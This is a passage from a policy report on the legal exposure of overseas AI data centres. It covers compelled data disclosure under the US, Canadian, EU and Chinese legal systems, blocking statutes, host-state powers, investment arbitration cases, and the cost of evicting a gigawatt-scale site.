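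Bingcang's refusal does not answer the other objections. Padilla told Bulatlat (2026) that a large piece of national land would serve American industrial and military needs whatever its legal status. *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a policy brief by opponents of the project, asks who would control the supply chains and who would bear the burdens. It warns of displaced farmers, pressure on water and more mining, while foreign companies and well-connected local businesses take most of the value. Philippine jurisdiction allows the government to regulate these harms but does not oblige it to do so.

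### What the United States would gain and lose

| | What Washington reportedly sought | What Philippine officials describe |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the site | US common law | Philippine law |
| Police entry | Only with US consent, if the site were like an embassy | Under ordinary law, normally with a judge's warrant |
| American staff | Diplomatic immunity, on some accounts | No special immunity |
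| Rent | None | None for two years, then a rate still to be set |
| Length | Two years, renewable for 99 | Up to 99 years |
| Likely approval needed | A treaty or new statute | A contract under existing statutes |

If Philippine law governed the hub, the United States could not keep local authorities out. If investigators suspected a cloud customer in the hub of fraud, a Philippine judge could issue a warrant to disclose, search or seize computer data. The Philippine Congress could change the tax or data rules during the lease. American staff accused of a crime would face Philippine courts, unless another agreement covered them.

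In return, Washington could avoid a Senate vote that it might lose, and American companies could get land for 99 years. Washington would also keep its authority over American operators as their home state. The Philippines has joined the convention on enforcing foreign arbitral awards, so companies could send disputes to arbitration in Singapore. They could also choose New York law for their contracts, but neither step would stop a search.

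Diplomatic status would also do little to secure the hub's power supply. Imee Marcos said the hub would need about 3 gigawatts, or 16 per cent of the grid on Luzon, the country's main island, while Munoz gives 5 gigawatts. China's state-owned State Grid owns 40 per cent of the corporation that runs the national grid, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on China. BCDA wants to generate power on the site or buy it through separate partnerships. Munoz notes that the BCDA law already lets the agency build and own utilities, and suggests that the agency could require that infrastructure to meet American-approved cybersecurity rules without giving up jurisdiction.

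If Washington's main concern is sensitive compute, it could ask for much less than 4,000 acres. A treaty could protect a single building that held US government data, as Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia does for Estonian data, and leave the factories under ordinary Philippine law. The treaty would still need the Senate's approval, but senators might accept one server hall more easily than a 4,000-acre zone under US law.

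## Who can order the operator to hand over data?

An American judge could order an American cloud company at New Clark City to hand over a customer's files, even if Philippine law governs everything there. This is *compelled disclosure*, a legal order that forces someone to hand over data they hold or control.

Such an order works where a search warrant would not. *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, notes that French police would probably arrest Canadian officers who turned up in Paris with an Ontario warrant.

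Governments traditionally obtain evidence from abroad through *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government asks another to collect the evidence under that other government's own law. Both governments check the request. This respects the second state's sovereignty but can take months. Ordering the company to hand over the data is quicker, and the state where the data is stored may never learn of the order.

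### Microsoft and the server in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Investigators linked the account to drug trafficking in the United States, but the emails were on a server in Ireland, according to Gibson Dunn's *United States v. Microsoft Corp., No. 17-2* (2018). Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails.

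The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, long before commercial cloud storage. The government argued that the disclosure was domestic because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, without agents going to Dublin. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland and that Congress had never extended the act abroad.

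A district court sided with the government in 2014 and held Microsoft in civil contempt, according to the case history in Midpage's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). Two years later, the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft. It presumed that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The court reasoned that the act mainly protects the privacy of stored messages, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would copy the messages.

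The ruling made access depend on where data was stored, which caused problems. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country a user gave when signing up, so a suspect in Ohio could put his emails out of reach by claiming to live in Ireland. Google moved files between countries automatically. When Google relied on the ruling in 2017, a judge in Philadelphia declined to follow it.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. On 23 March Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, and the government obtained a new warrant under it (*Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*, 2018). On 17 April the court found that no live dispute remained and vacated the 2016 ruling (*United States v. Microsoft Corp., 584 U.S. ___ (2018)*, Justia, 2018). It also told the lower courts to erase the contempt finding against Microsoft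 (text of the opinion, FindLaw, 2018).

### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to title 18 of the U.S. Code, which requires a provider to disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. This settled the issue in the Microsoft case, which was whether a provider had to disclose data stored abroad.

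To decide whether a company has "control" of data under the test, American courts generally ask whether it has the legal right to obtain the data, and some also ask whether it can do so in practice. An American operator that administers a customer's servers in the Gulf would probably meet either version, while a landlord that supplies the building and electricity but cannot log in probably would not.

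A court still needs jurisdiction over the provider, and the act did not change the rules for establishing it. But a court can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that has an American office or does enough business in the United States.

Under section 2703 of the U.S. Code, prosecutors need a warrant for the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less, and they normally get one for older messages too. To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Prosecutors need only a subpoena for basic account details, such as a customer's name and payment method.

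The act also lets providers object to an order that conflicts with foreign law, as the law firm Shearman notes. The provider must file within 14 days, the customer must be neither an American nor a resident of the United States, and disclosure would have to break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. Even then, the judge quashes or narrows the order only if the interests of justice require it.

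A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The United States has also negotiated with Canada and the European Union but apparently has not yet concluded an agreement with either, and no Gulf state appears to have one. These agreements mainly speed up disclosure. For example, British police can send an order directly to an American provider, as long as they do not target Americans or people in the United States. A state that signs an agreement gives its companies a better defence against American orders, but it also agrees to let them comply with more of those orders.

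If the foreign government does not qualify, the provider can still appeal to *comity*, the respect that courts give to other states' laws. The judge weighs how important and specific the request is, where the data came from, whether it can be obtained another way, and each state's interests. Companies often lose these appeals to comity. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not take away an American court's power to order it.

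Few published figures show how often American orders reach foreign governments' data. Amazon's cloud business said in 2025 that it had given the US government no content that companies or governments stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that there had never been such a disclosure of the public-sector data in question, but that he could not guarantee there never would be. Both companies want to reassure customers, and secrecy rules limit what they may publish about intelligence orders. Still, criminal orders for a foreign ministry's files seem to be rare.

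### Intelligence collection under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives American intelligence agencies a separate power to make companies help them, without requiring evidence of a crime. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures for choosing targets and handling the results, and a special court approves them for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves and send directives to the providers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

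A target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, and the purpose must be to collect foreign intelligence. A European tax official could qualify. The warrant requirement long debated in Congress would not help that official, because it concerns searches for Americans' communications. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

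In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company did not count as a provider under FISA Section 702, after examining each of its services separately (ZwillGen, a law firm, 2023). The New York Times identified the company as a cloud data centre, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the breadth of the definition Congress later adopted. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025).

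Lawyers at ZwillGen warned that similar wording in an earlier draft seemed to cover colocation companies, which rent space to other firms' servers, and even business landlords. The CLOUD Act applies to companies that control the data, while this definition covers companies with access to the machines. An American company that only maintains the servers might therefore fall outside the CLOUD Act but still have to assist under this definition.

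Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress had postponed its expiry from 30 April (U.S. Congress (2026)). Collection continues because the transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court reportedly approved the current set in March, which allows collection until 17 March 2027 (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A provider can challenge a directive in that court, which can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys.

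In November 2026 the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. No renewal appears to have passed by early December. Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect a foreign engineer or journalist much better than the present system does, but it would do much less for a European ministry, because a foreign government is by definition a foreign power.

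It is unclear how far either power reaches into a data hall abroad. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States, so it would be harder to apply to a register that never leaves the Gulf than to email that passes through Virginia. The orders are secret, and outsiders cannot check how the government interprets them. American agencies may also spy abroad on presidential authority, without ordering any company to help.

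### Canada's order to OVHcloud

Some European governments choose European cloud companies to avoid American orders for data. The largest of these companies, the French firm OVHcloud, now faces criminal charges in Canada for not handing over data stored abroad.

On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to produce records linked to four internet addresses, whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted account details and metadata for a national security investigation, not the contents of messages. A French statute of 1968 forbids giving certain business information to foreign authorities outside official channels, with penalties of up to six months in prison and a €90,000 fine, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry warned twice that direct disclosure would be illegal. The justice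 ministry promised to speed up a request for legal assistance, and OVHcloud preserved the data in the meantime.

Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order in September 2025. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because the group runs data centres there and its website presents it as a single global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, since it had once helped the police with an address hosted in Germany. She considered the treaty route optional and gave the French statute little weight because France rarely enforces it.

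Other Canadian courts had issued similar orders before. An Alberta court relied on a virtual presence when it ordered Facebook to identify an Instagram user (McCarthy Tétrault). McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes a Quebec order that required Snapchat to produce data it kept in California. The lawyer at privacylawyer.ca thinks these cases are a poor guide to OVHcloud's. In the leading one, the classified-advertising site Craigslist had told the police that it would obey an order, and Facebook complied with its order, but OVHcloud refused from the start. He also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing on a request to head office is cooperation, not control.

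He represents companies that receive such orders, so he is not neutral. His best point is that the police could have obtained the same records through the treaty within weeks, without asking anyone to break the law. The judge answered that the treaty can be slow and that national security outweighed comity. But France had offered to act quickly, so this is a weak case for bypassing the treaty.

OVHcloud took the ruling to a higher Ontario court in October 2025. On 31 July 2026 it confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with disobeying the order and obstructing justice, and that they intend to contest the charges (OVHcloud (2026)). So a government that hires a non-American operator can avoid American courts and still be exposed to the courts of every country where the operator sells its services.

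Canadian courts sometimes accommodate foreign law. In a civil case, an Ontario court let BMW black out irrelevant personal data because of European privacy law, according to Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024), which BMW's lawyers wrote. BMW still had to produce the relevant material, so this was a much smaller concession than the one OVHcloud wanted.

### Orders from Europe and China

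The European Union has its own system for ordering data directly from companies, the e-Evidence Regulation, which by its own terms has applied since 18 August 2026. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* compares it to the American law, because a court in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data wherever it is stored. The regulation also covers companies from outside the EU that offer services there, and they must name a legal representative to receive orders. A provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and a fine for non-compliance can reach 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

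Two of the regulation's rules matter for government data. Under the first, if a provider stores data for a public authority, only that authority's own state may issue a production order for it. French prosecutors therefore cannot use the regulation to get a Polish ministry's files from the ministry's cloud company. Under the second, a provider that would have to break a non-EU country's law to comply can object, and a court in the state that issued the order then weighs the interests on both sides. The court may uphold the order even if it finds that the laws conflict.

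China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, they must also cooperate when the police or state security services collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. China has no public equivalent of the motion to quash that an American company can file. Chinese officials have denied that the state requires companies to hand over data from abroad, but the intelligence law has no clause limiting the duty to data in China. A Chinese operator with its managers and assets in China would find it hard to refuse a request for data.

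### Laws that forbid disclosure

A *blocking law* forbids or restricts obeying a foreign state's order to disclose data. The French statute in the OVHcloud case is one of the oldest. Newer blocking laws differ in what they protect and in where the data must be for the law to apply. The second difference matters more for a data centre abroad.

| Law | Data protected | Where the data must be | When disclosure is allowed |
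|---|---|---|---|
| French statute of 1968 | Business and technical information wanted as foreign evidence | Anywhere | Through a treaty |
| GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data under EU law | Anywhere, if the GDPR applies | Under an international agreement, or another GDPR ground for transfer |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data | In the EU | Under an international agreement, or if the foreign system meets set conditions |
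| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data | In China | With government approval |
| US Stored Communications Act | Contents of customers' communications | Not stated | Under a CLOUD Act agreement or through a US court |

The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data has legal effect in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article still allows transfers on other grounds, including a narrow exception for important public interests that EU or national law recognises. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

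The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends a similar idea to non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where access would conflict with EU or national law. If there is no international agreement, a provider may comply with an order only if it is specific and proportionate, and if a foreign court can review it and take European legal interests into account. The provider must then hand over as little data as it can and usually tell the customer first, though it may delay this notice for as long as a police investigation requires.

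Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the government's approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) in serious cases, and the company may lose its licence.

Neither the Chinese article nor Article 32 of the Data Act covers data moved to the Gulf, because both depend on where the data is stored. A European ministry that sends a geological database or an AI model abroad loses the protection of Article 32. Its personal data keeps some protection under the GDPR, which applies to the ministry wherever it stores the data.

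The US law in the table is also a blocking law, though Americans seldom call it that. It bars providers that serve the public from giving customers' messages to a foreign government without a recognised legal basis. A Gulf prosecutor who wants emails from an American company may therefore get the same answer that Canada got from OVHcloud.

The strength of a blocking law depends on its enforcement. France's best-known conviction under the 1968 statute, which its highest court upheld in 2007, ended in a fine of €10,000. France could make the statute more persuasive to foreign judges by prosecuting companies that obey foreign orders, but it would then be punishing its own companies for a situation another state had created.

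### What providers must publish

To weigh these risks, a customer needs to know who can issue orders to its provider. Article 28 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to publish on their websites, and keep up to date, which jurisdiction the infrastructure for each service is subject to. They must also describe there in general terms how they prevent unlawful foreign access to non-personal data held in the EU, and their contracts must list these websites. The requirements also apply to providers from outside the EU that have customers in the EU.

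But the wording refers to the infrastructure, not the company. An American provider could take it to mean only the servers' location, and list "United Arab Emirates" for a hall in Abu Dhabi without mentioning the United States. A ministry should therefore also ask for the names of the operator's parent company, its subcontractors and anyone else who can log in.

### One hall, three states

Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware runs a data hall in a Gulf state for the Polish finance ministry. The hall stores a tax register and the ministry's email, and the company's engineers can administer the servers from Seattle. The United States is the home state, the Gulf state is the host state, and Poland is the guest state. Poland has no treaty with the host state.

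| | United States | Gulf state | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can order | The company | The company's local branch and staff | The company, through its EU representative |
| What it can demand | Emails with a warrant; account records with less | Whatever its own procedure allows | Its own data under the contract; evidence for Polish cases |
| Main defence | Objections to the warrant; comity | US ban on giving messages to foreign governments | Review of a conflict with foreign law |
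| Price of refusing | Contempt fines | Fines, arrest of staff, seizure of machines | EU fines, loss of the contract |

Suppose American prosecutors suspect a Polish tax official of taking bribes from an American firm and obtain a warrant for his mailbox. The operator can object that the warrant is too broad. It cannot use the CLOUD Act's special procedure, because Poland has no agreement under that act. It can ask the court to respect European law and point to the legal-assistance treaty between the United States and Poland. The judge may also forbid the operator to tell the official's ministry, in which case Poland cannot object.

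State immunity gives Poland little protection here, because the warrant requires an American company to send a copy of a file and does not involve suing Poland or seizing its property. Poland could argue that its government archives deserve respect, and the US government might well listen for diplomatic reasons. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should seek data from an organisation itself, rather than its cloud provider, if that would not harm the investigation.

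The Gulf state's position is simpler because the machines and some of the staff are on its territory. If its prosecutors want the tax register, they can order the local manager to produce it. The company's lawyers in Seattle may reply that American law forbids them to release the ministry's emails, but the local manager could be jailed for refusing. The police could also seize the disks. A statute like Bahrain's would improve Poland's position if the host had designated Poland.

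Poland rarely needs an order to get its own data, because it can log in. Its power over the company is mostly the power to forbid it to hand over data. The GDPR still covers personal data in the register, and the contract for sending that data to the Gulf will usually contain the EU's standard clauses. These require the company to tell the ministry about a foreign order if it lawfully can, and to challenge the order if it has good reason to think it unlawful.

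If the American judge insists on disclosure and the Polish data-protection authority objects, no higher court decides between them, and international law does not rank their claims. The company can ask the judge for time so that the US government can use the treaty. If the judge refuses, the company must choose which law to break. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion, although the banks argued that Chinese law barred direct disclosure. A company that is sure to be fined daily at home, but might be fined in Europe only years later, will probably obey the court at home.

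### A different operator

The Delaware company might set up a Gulf subsidiary to sign the contract and run the hall. The host state could compel the subsidiary more easily, but the arrangement would offer little protection from American orders because a parent can usually direct a company it owns. A Quebec court reached that conclusion in 2025 when it ordered Toronto-Dominion Bank to produce a foreign subsidiary's records. The subsidiary would offer more protection if local directors could lawfully refuse the parent's instructions and engineers in Seattle had no passwords. An American judge might still find that the parent could change those arrangements whenever it wished.

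If Gulf investors own the operator, the United States loses its most obvious target for an order to hand over data. American courts could reach the operator only if it did enough business in the United States. Washington might still order an American software supplier with remote maintenance access to hand over whatever data it could reach. The drawback for Poland is a greater risk from the host state, which is now also the operator's home state. The local manager has no American parent company for support, and the American ban on giving messages to foreign governments probably no longer applies.

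Whether the customer holds the encryption keys matters more than either form of ownership. If Poland encrypts the files before they leave Warsaw and keeps the keys there, the operator can hand over only encrypted files, account details and connection records. Nobody can get readable files without the ministry's cooperation, which no foreign court has a practical way to compel. The protection is weaker if the hall has to process the data, because the machines then normally need it in readable form.

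### Do the laws reach model weights?

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act for messages and files, and an AI model's weights are not obviously either. Whether the act covers them depends partly on who owns them. If the Polish ministry stores its own model in the hall, the American company is a "remote computing service". The law firm Alston & Bird explains that this term means computer storage or processing for the public. The act covers content that such a service receives electronically from a customer and stores for them, as well as material it creates by processing that content. Weights that the ministry uploads fit the first description, and weights that it trains in the hall from its own data fit the second fairly well. The CLOUD Act would then extend an order to the copy in the Gulf.

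If the American company owns the model, it is not storing a customer's data, so these provisions do not apply. But this gap in the act gives the company little protection, because prosecutors can use an ordinary subpoena, which also covers things a company controls abroad.

A government with the power to demand a model's weights still needs grounds for doing so. A criminal warrant requires probable cause that the weights are evidence, which is plausible if somebody has stolen a model or trained it to produce illegal images. A prosecutor cannot get a warrant merely because the model is valuable. Intelligence agencies face fewer such constraints, since the capabilities of another state's military model could count as foreign intelligence. But Section 702 collection works by selecting phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a stored file of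 weights.

Definitions elsewhere are broader. China's Data Security Law covers any electronic record of information, which would include weights. The e-Evidence Regulation treats nearly all digital data other than account or traffic information as content. But its public-authority rule would protect the Polish ministry's model from other member states' orders.

No court appears to have ruled publicly on a government order for a customer's model weights. The nearest comparison may be a 2024 case in which an Ontario court refused to make ModiFace, a Canadian augmented-reality company, produce readable source code for an American class action against Amazon. The judge found the request too broad, unnecessary and contrary to Canadian public policy, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario court limits enforcement of disclosure request in US privacy lawsuit*. A developer could use similar arguments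 to offer test results or supervised access in place of the weights. But ModiFace was not a party to the lawsuit, and the American court had to ask a Canadian one for help. An American judge who can fine the developer directly has less need to accept such an offer.

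## What can the host state still do after promising to stay out?

The host state can send police into a data centre, and it controls the border, the power grid and the laws that apply there. A promise to stay out, like the one Luxembourg made to Estonia, limits only some of these powers. For each of the others, the owner of the machines needs to know whether any legal protection would stop the host or only let the owner claim compensation afterwards. Foreign courts have less direct control over the site. An American judge, for example, can fine a cloud company but cannot send anyone into its data hall in the Gulf.

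### Search, seizure and pressure on staff

Police with a warrant can normally enter a data hall and copy the disks or carry away the servers. Inviolability is the only common legal protection meant to prevent this, and it works only if the host's officials obey it. An investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, would at most bring compensation for the lost machines.

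If the premises are inviolable, the host state's officers can't enter, but a judge could still order the technicians to export files. Immunity for staff, as in Saudi Arabia's draft law for Private Hubs, would protect them from such orders, but few governments would give it to a private company's local employees.

The host can also refuse visas to foreign engineers or hold replacement chips at customs, without accusing the operator of anything. A cluster steadily loses capacity if nobody replaces its failed parts. No published award seems to concern a host that degraded a data centre in this way, and the operator would struggle to prove that the delays were deliberate.

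A hosting treaty can name the staff who will get visas and set a time limit for customs decisions. The Estonian agreement does neither, which probably matters little between two EU members, whose citizens can travel freely. A guest state outside the EU would want both clauses. A large stock of spare parts on site would also help, and work faster than arbitration.

### Electricity, water and cables

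A host state that has promised not to enter can still cut the power. Under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, if an event beyond either state's control interrupts communications, the Estonian room gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. The agreement has no such rule for electricity. Estonia could argue that a room without power is not in the "full working condition" that Luxembourg promised, and arbitrators might agree, but their decision would come long after the batteries had run out.

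If the power is cut, a private operator may be entitled to damages under its contract with the power company. On-site generators can keep the data centre running, as long as the host state lets the fuel through.

Governments more often restrict new grid connections than cut off existing ones. Ireland's regulator stopped new connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that offers to represent investors in such disputes. When the regulator allowed connections again in December 2025, it required new sites to have generators or batteries that match the power they draw from the grid. They must also get 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources within six years. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and still approves few. In Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, the approval committee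 looks closely at applicants' plans for water, according to a lawyer cited in w.media's *To ban, or not to ban, that is the question for Malaysia*.

Such measures can hurt a foreign company that has built half of a campus and needs power for the rest. An investment treaty may help if the host singled out foreigners or broke a specific promise. Ontario, for example, gave the company Windstream a contract for offshore wind power and then imposed a moratorium on offshore wind. Arbitrators found that the government had left Windstream in legal limbo and awarded it C$25.2 million, but the award did not give it permission to build.

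### New laws and emergency powers

The host's parliament can change the rules after the data centre is built. Thailand's telecoms regulator, for instance, is preparing limits on foreign dominance. These could apply wherever a foreigner influences a company's policies or the choice of its directors. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins advises owners of existing data centres to follow the proposal.

Investors try to protect themselves with a *stabilisation clause*, a promise that later laws will not worsen their position. One type freezes the law as it stood on the day of signing. Another lets the law change but requires the state to compensate the investor for any loss, for example through lower taxes. Neither type stops parliament from passing a new law. If the state applies that law to the investor, the investor has a claim for breach of contract, provided whoever signed the clause had authority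 to bind the state.

Spain's solar and wind disputes show that a specific promise can matter a great deal. In 2007 Spain guaranteed renewable energy producers a fixed price for the life of their plants, and between 2010 and 2014 it replaced that system with a less generous one. Foreign investors brought more than fifty claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Quinn Emanuel report that tribunals were more likely to side with Spain when investors had relied only on general legislation, while investors who had received more individualised assurances recovered money. A data-centre company should therefore ask for a commitment that names its project, because a tax break open to everyone is a weaker basis for a claim.

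In an emergency, a government may requisition fuel, ration electricity or order networks to shut down. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is exempt from requisition, but a private company must rely on an investment treaty for protection, and many of these treaties make an exception for essential security. A host could plausibly argue that a large AI cluster concerns its security, and the company might then get little or no compensation.

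### Taking over the site

*Expropriation* means that a state takes private property. It can be direct, as when soldiers occupy the building, or indirect, as when the owner keeps the title but the property loses nearly all its value because the state has revoked a permit. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that allowed the Canadian company Bear Creek to develop a silver mine, and arbitrators ruled that this was an indirect expropriation. International law generally allows a state to expropriate foreigners' property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate, follows a fair procedure and pays compensation.

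The property can be a lease or a permit as well as a building. This matters in the Gulf, where developers seldom own the land. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) explains that most data centres there are built under long-term rights to use land, such as a *musataha*, which lets the holder build on someone else's plot.

Foreign investors usually claim compensation through *investor-state arbitration*, in which they sue the host state before arbitrators instead of in its own courts. The investor notifies the government and usually has to allow some months for negotiation. The arbitrators then decide whether the treaty covers the investment, whether the state broke the treaty and how much the state owes. They seldom order a state to restore a permit or repeal a law.

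A company can use this procedure only if its own country has a suitable treaty with the host. The United States has one with Bahrain but appears to have none with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or the Philippines. An American company could invest there through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, but it has to do so before a dispute is foreseeable. Quinn Emanuel warns that tribunals may treat a later restructuring as an abuse. A guest state that owns its own servers would normally use the arbitration clause in its hosting treaty, though Baker Botts lawyers write in Bloomberg Law that investment treaties could apply in parallel.

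A host state can also ignore an order to give the site back. DP World, Dubai's state-owned ports company, held a 50-year concession from 2006 to run a container terminal in Djibouti. In February 2018 Djibouti seized the terminal and forced the company's employees to leave the country, according to Garowe Online's *DP World Wins Court Ruling Over Djibouti Port Terminal Seizure*. It relied on a new law about strategic infrastructure contracts, according to Nation's *US court enforces $200 million award for DP World against Djibouti*. Arbitrators found within months that the concession was still valid, and in January 2020 they ordered Djibouti to return the terminal. The government did not comply, according to Dubai Media Office's *Arbitration tribunal rejects Djibouti port company bid to escape contract*, which gives the company's side. Gulf News' *London court rules Djibouti acted illegally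 in seizing DP World terminal* later put the unpaid awards at $685 million.

### Fifteen years over two satellites

A dispute about Indian satellites shows how the security exception works and how long compensation can take. In 2005 Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, agreed to lease radio spectrum on two satellites to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. In 2011 the government decided it needed the spectrum for national purposes, and Antrix ended the contract. A host state that wanted a foreign company's computing capacity for itself could do much the same.

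Devas's Mauritian shareholders began arbitration in 2012 under the investment treaty between India and Mauritius. In 2016 the arbitrators found that India had denied them fair and equitable treatment, a standard in most investment treaties. But they accepted that 60 per cent of the government's decision came under the treaty's security exception, according to Bar and Bench's *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors’ plea*. The shareholders could recover only for the rest. With interest, their award is now worth more than €195 million.

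India does not appear to have paid. In 2026 the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because India had not waived its state immunity. The court rejected the shareholders' argument that India had done so by joining the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign arbitral awards. Britain's Supreme Court has found such a waiver under the ICSID Convention, a separate treaty for investment disputes, but the Court of Appeal distinguished that treaty from the New York Convention. India never joined the ICSID Convention. The Gulf hosts and the Philippines have, so an investor in those countries would have a better chance in an English court, though it would still have to find property that the court could seize.

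Devas itself had claimed against Antrix under the contract, and arbitrators awarded it $562.5 million in 2015. American courts have put the total at $1.29 billion with interest, according to Advanced Television's *Devas vs Antrix rumbles on* (2026). India says the whole deal was a fraud. *The Indian Satellite Saga and Retaliation* reports that India's Supreme Court found collusion between Devas, Antrix and Indian officials, and that the Delhi High Court then set the award aside. Devas was heard in the Supreme Court case, but by a court of the state that had cancelled its project.

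Courts elsewhere have not treated the Indian rulings as final. In March 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court left in place a judgment that allows enforcement in the Netherlands, as Aceris Law's *Devas v. Antrix* (2026) reports. A US appeals court has confirmed that American courts have jurisdiction over Antrix, according to Free Press Journal's *US appeals court upholds $562.5 million award against Antrix*. Devas may eventually collect some of the money, but by then its satellite service will be at least fifteen years late. In a comparable dispute over a data centre, AI chips from the year of the cancellation would have been scrapped long before any payment.

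### Leaving a one-gigawatt site

If the host state lawfully ends the arrangement, the operator has until the end of the notice period to leave. The notice period in Estonia's agreement is 24 months, while customers of a Saudi Virtual Hub would have 120 days to retrieve their data. How useful those periods would be for a large AI site depends on how much of it the operator can remove.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion, or 68 per cent, is for computing hardware, mainly chips, servers and network equipment. The other $14 billion pays for the building, power and cooling equipment, labour and land.

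A newer estimate gives almost the same split. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, so the racks would cost about $32 billion, or 69 per cent of the total. The operator would have to remove about 30 racks a day to clear them all in 120 days.

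It is harder to say how fast the chips lose value. Most operators write off their servers over six years, according to theCUBE Research, and Amazon has shortened the period to five for some of its own. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices do not support even five years. Buyers of used chips need power and cooling to run them, and most companies that have both would be sellers.

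SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The shortage would have kept an evicted operator's chips valuable, but it would not have helped the operator much, because data centre space was also scarce and it would have had nowhere to install them.

Suppose the hardware is new when the notice arrives and loses its value evenly over five years, or $6 billion a year. Suppose also that the operator starts building a replacement site at once and keeps the old one running until the last day of the notice period. The American sites that Epoch AI tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

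| | 120 days' notice | 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Value the chips lose while still working at the old site | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Time in storage if the new site takes 1 year | 8 months | None |
| Value lost in storage | $4 billion | None |
| Time in storage if the new site takes 3.6 years | 39 months | 19 months |
| Value lost in storage | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Buildings, power equipment and other fixed costs left behind | $14 billion | $14 billion |

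The chips can earn money during the notice period but not in storage, so the longer notice saves the operator between $4 billion and $10 billion. If the hardware lasted only three years, it would be worthless before the slower replacement site opened. These figures exclude transport, damage, lost customers and any export licence the chips need for the move.

The operator might sell the fixed part, but the host state's rules would limit who could buy it. Covington notes that only Gulf nationals can own land in some areas of the Gulf. An operator with 120 days to find a buyer would probably have to accept a very low price.

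A model's weights are much easier to move. A two-terabyte file would transfer in less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. So 120 days is plenty for a company that cares mainly about its model, but even 24 months may be too short for the owners and lenders who paid for the site.

### Would a host really do it?

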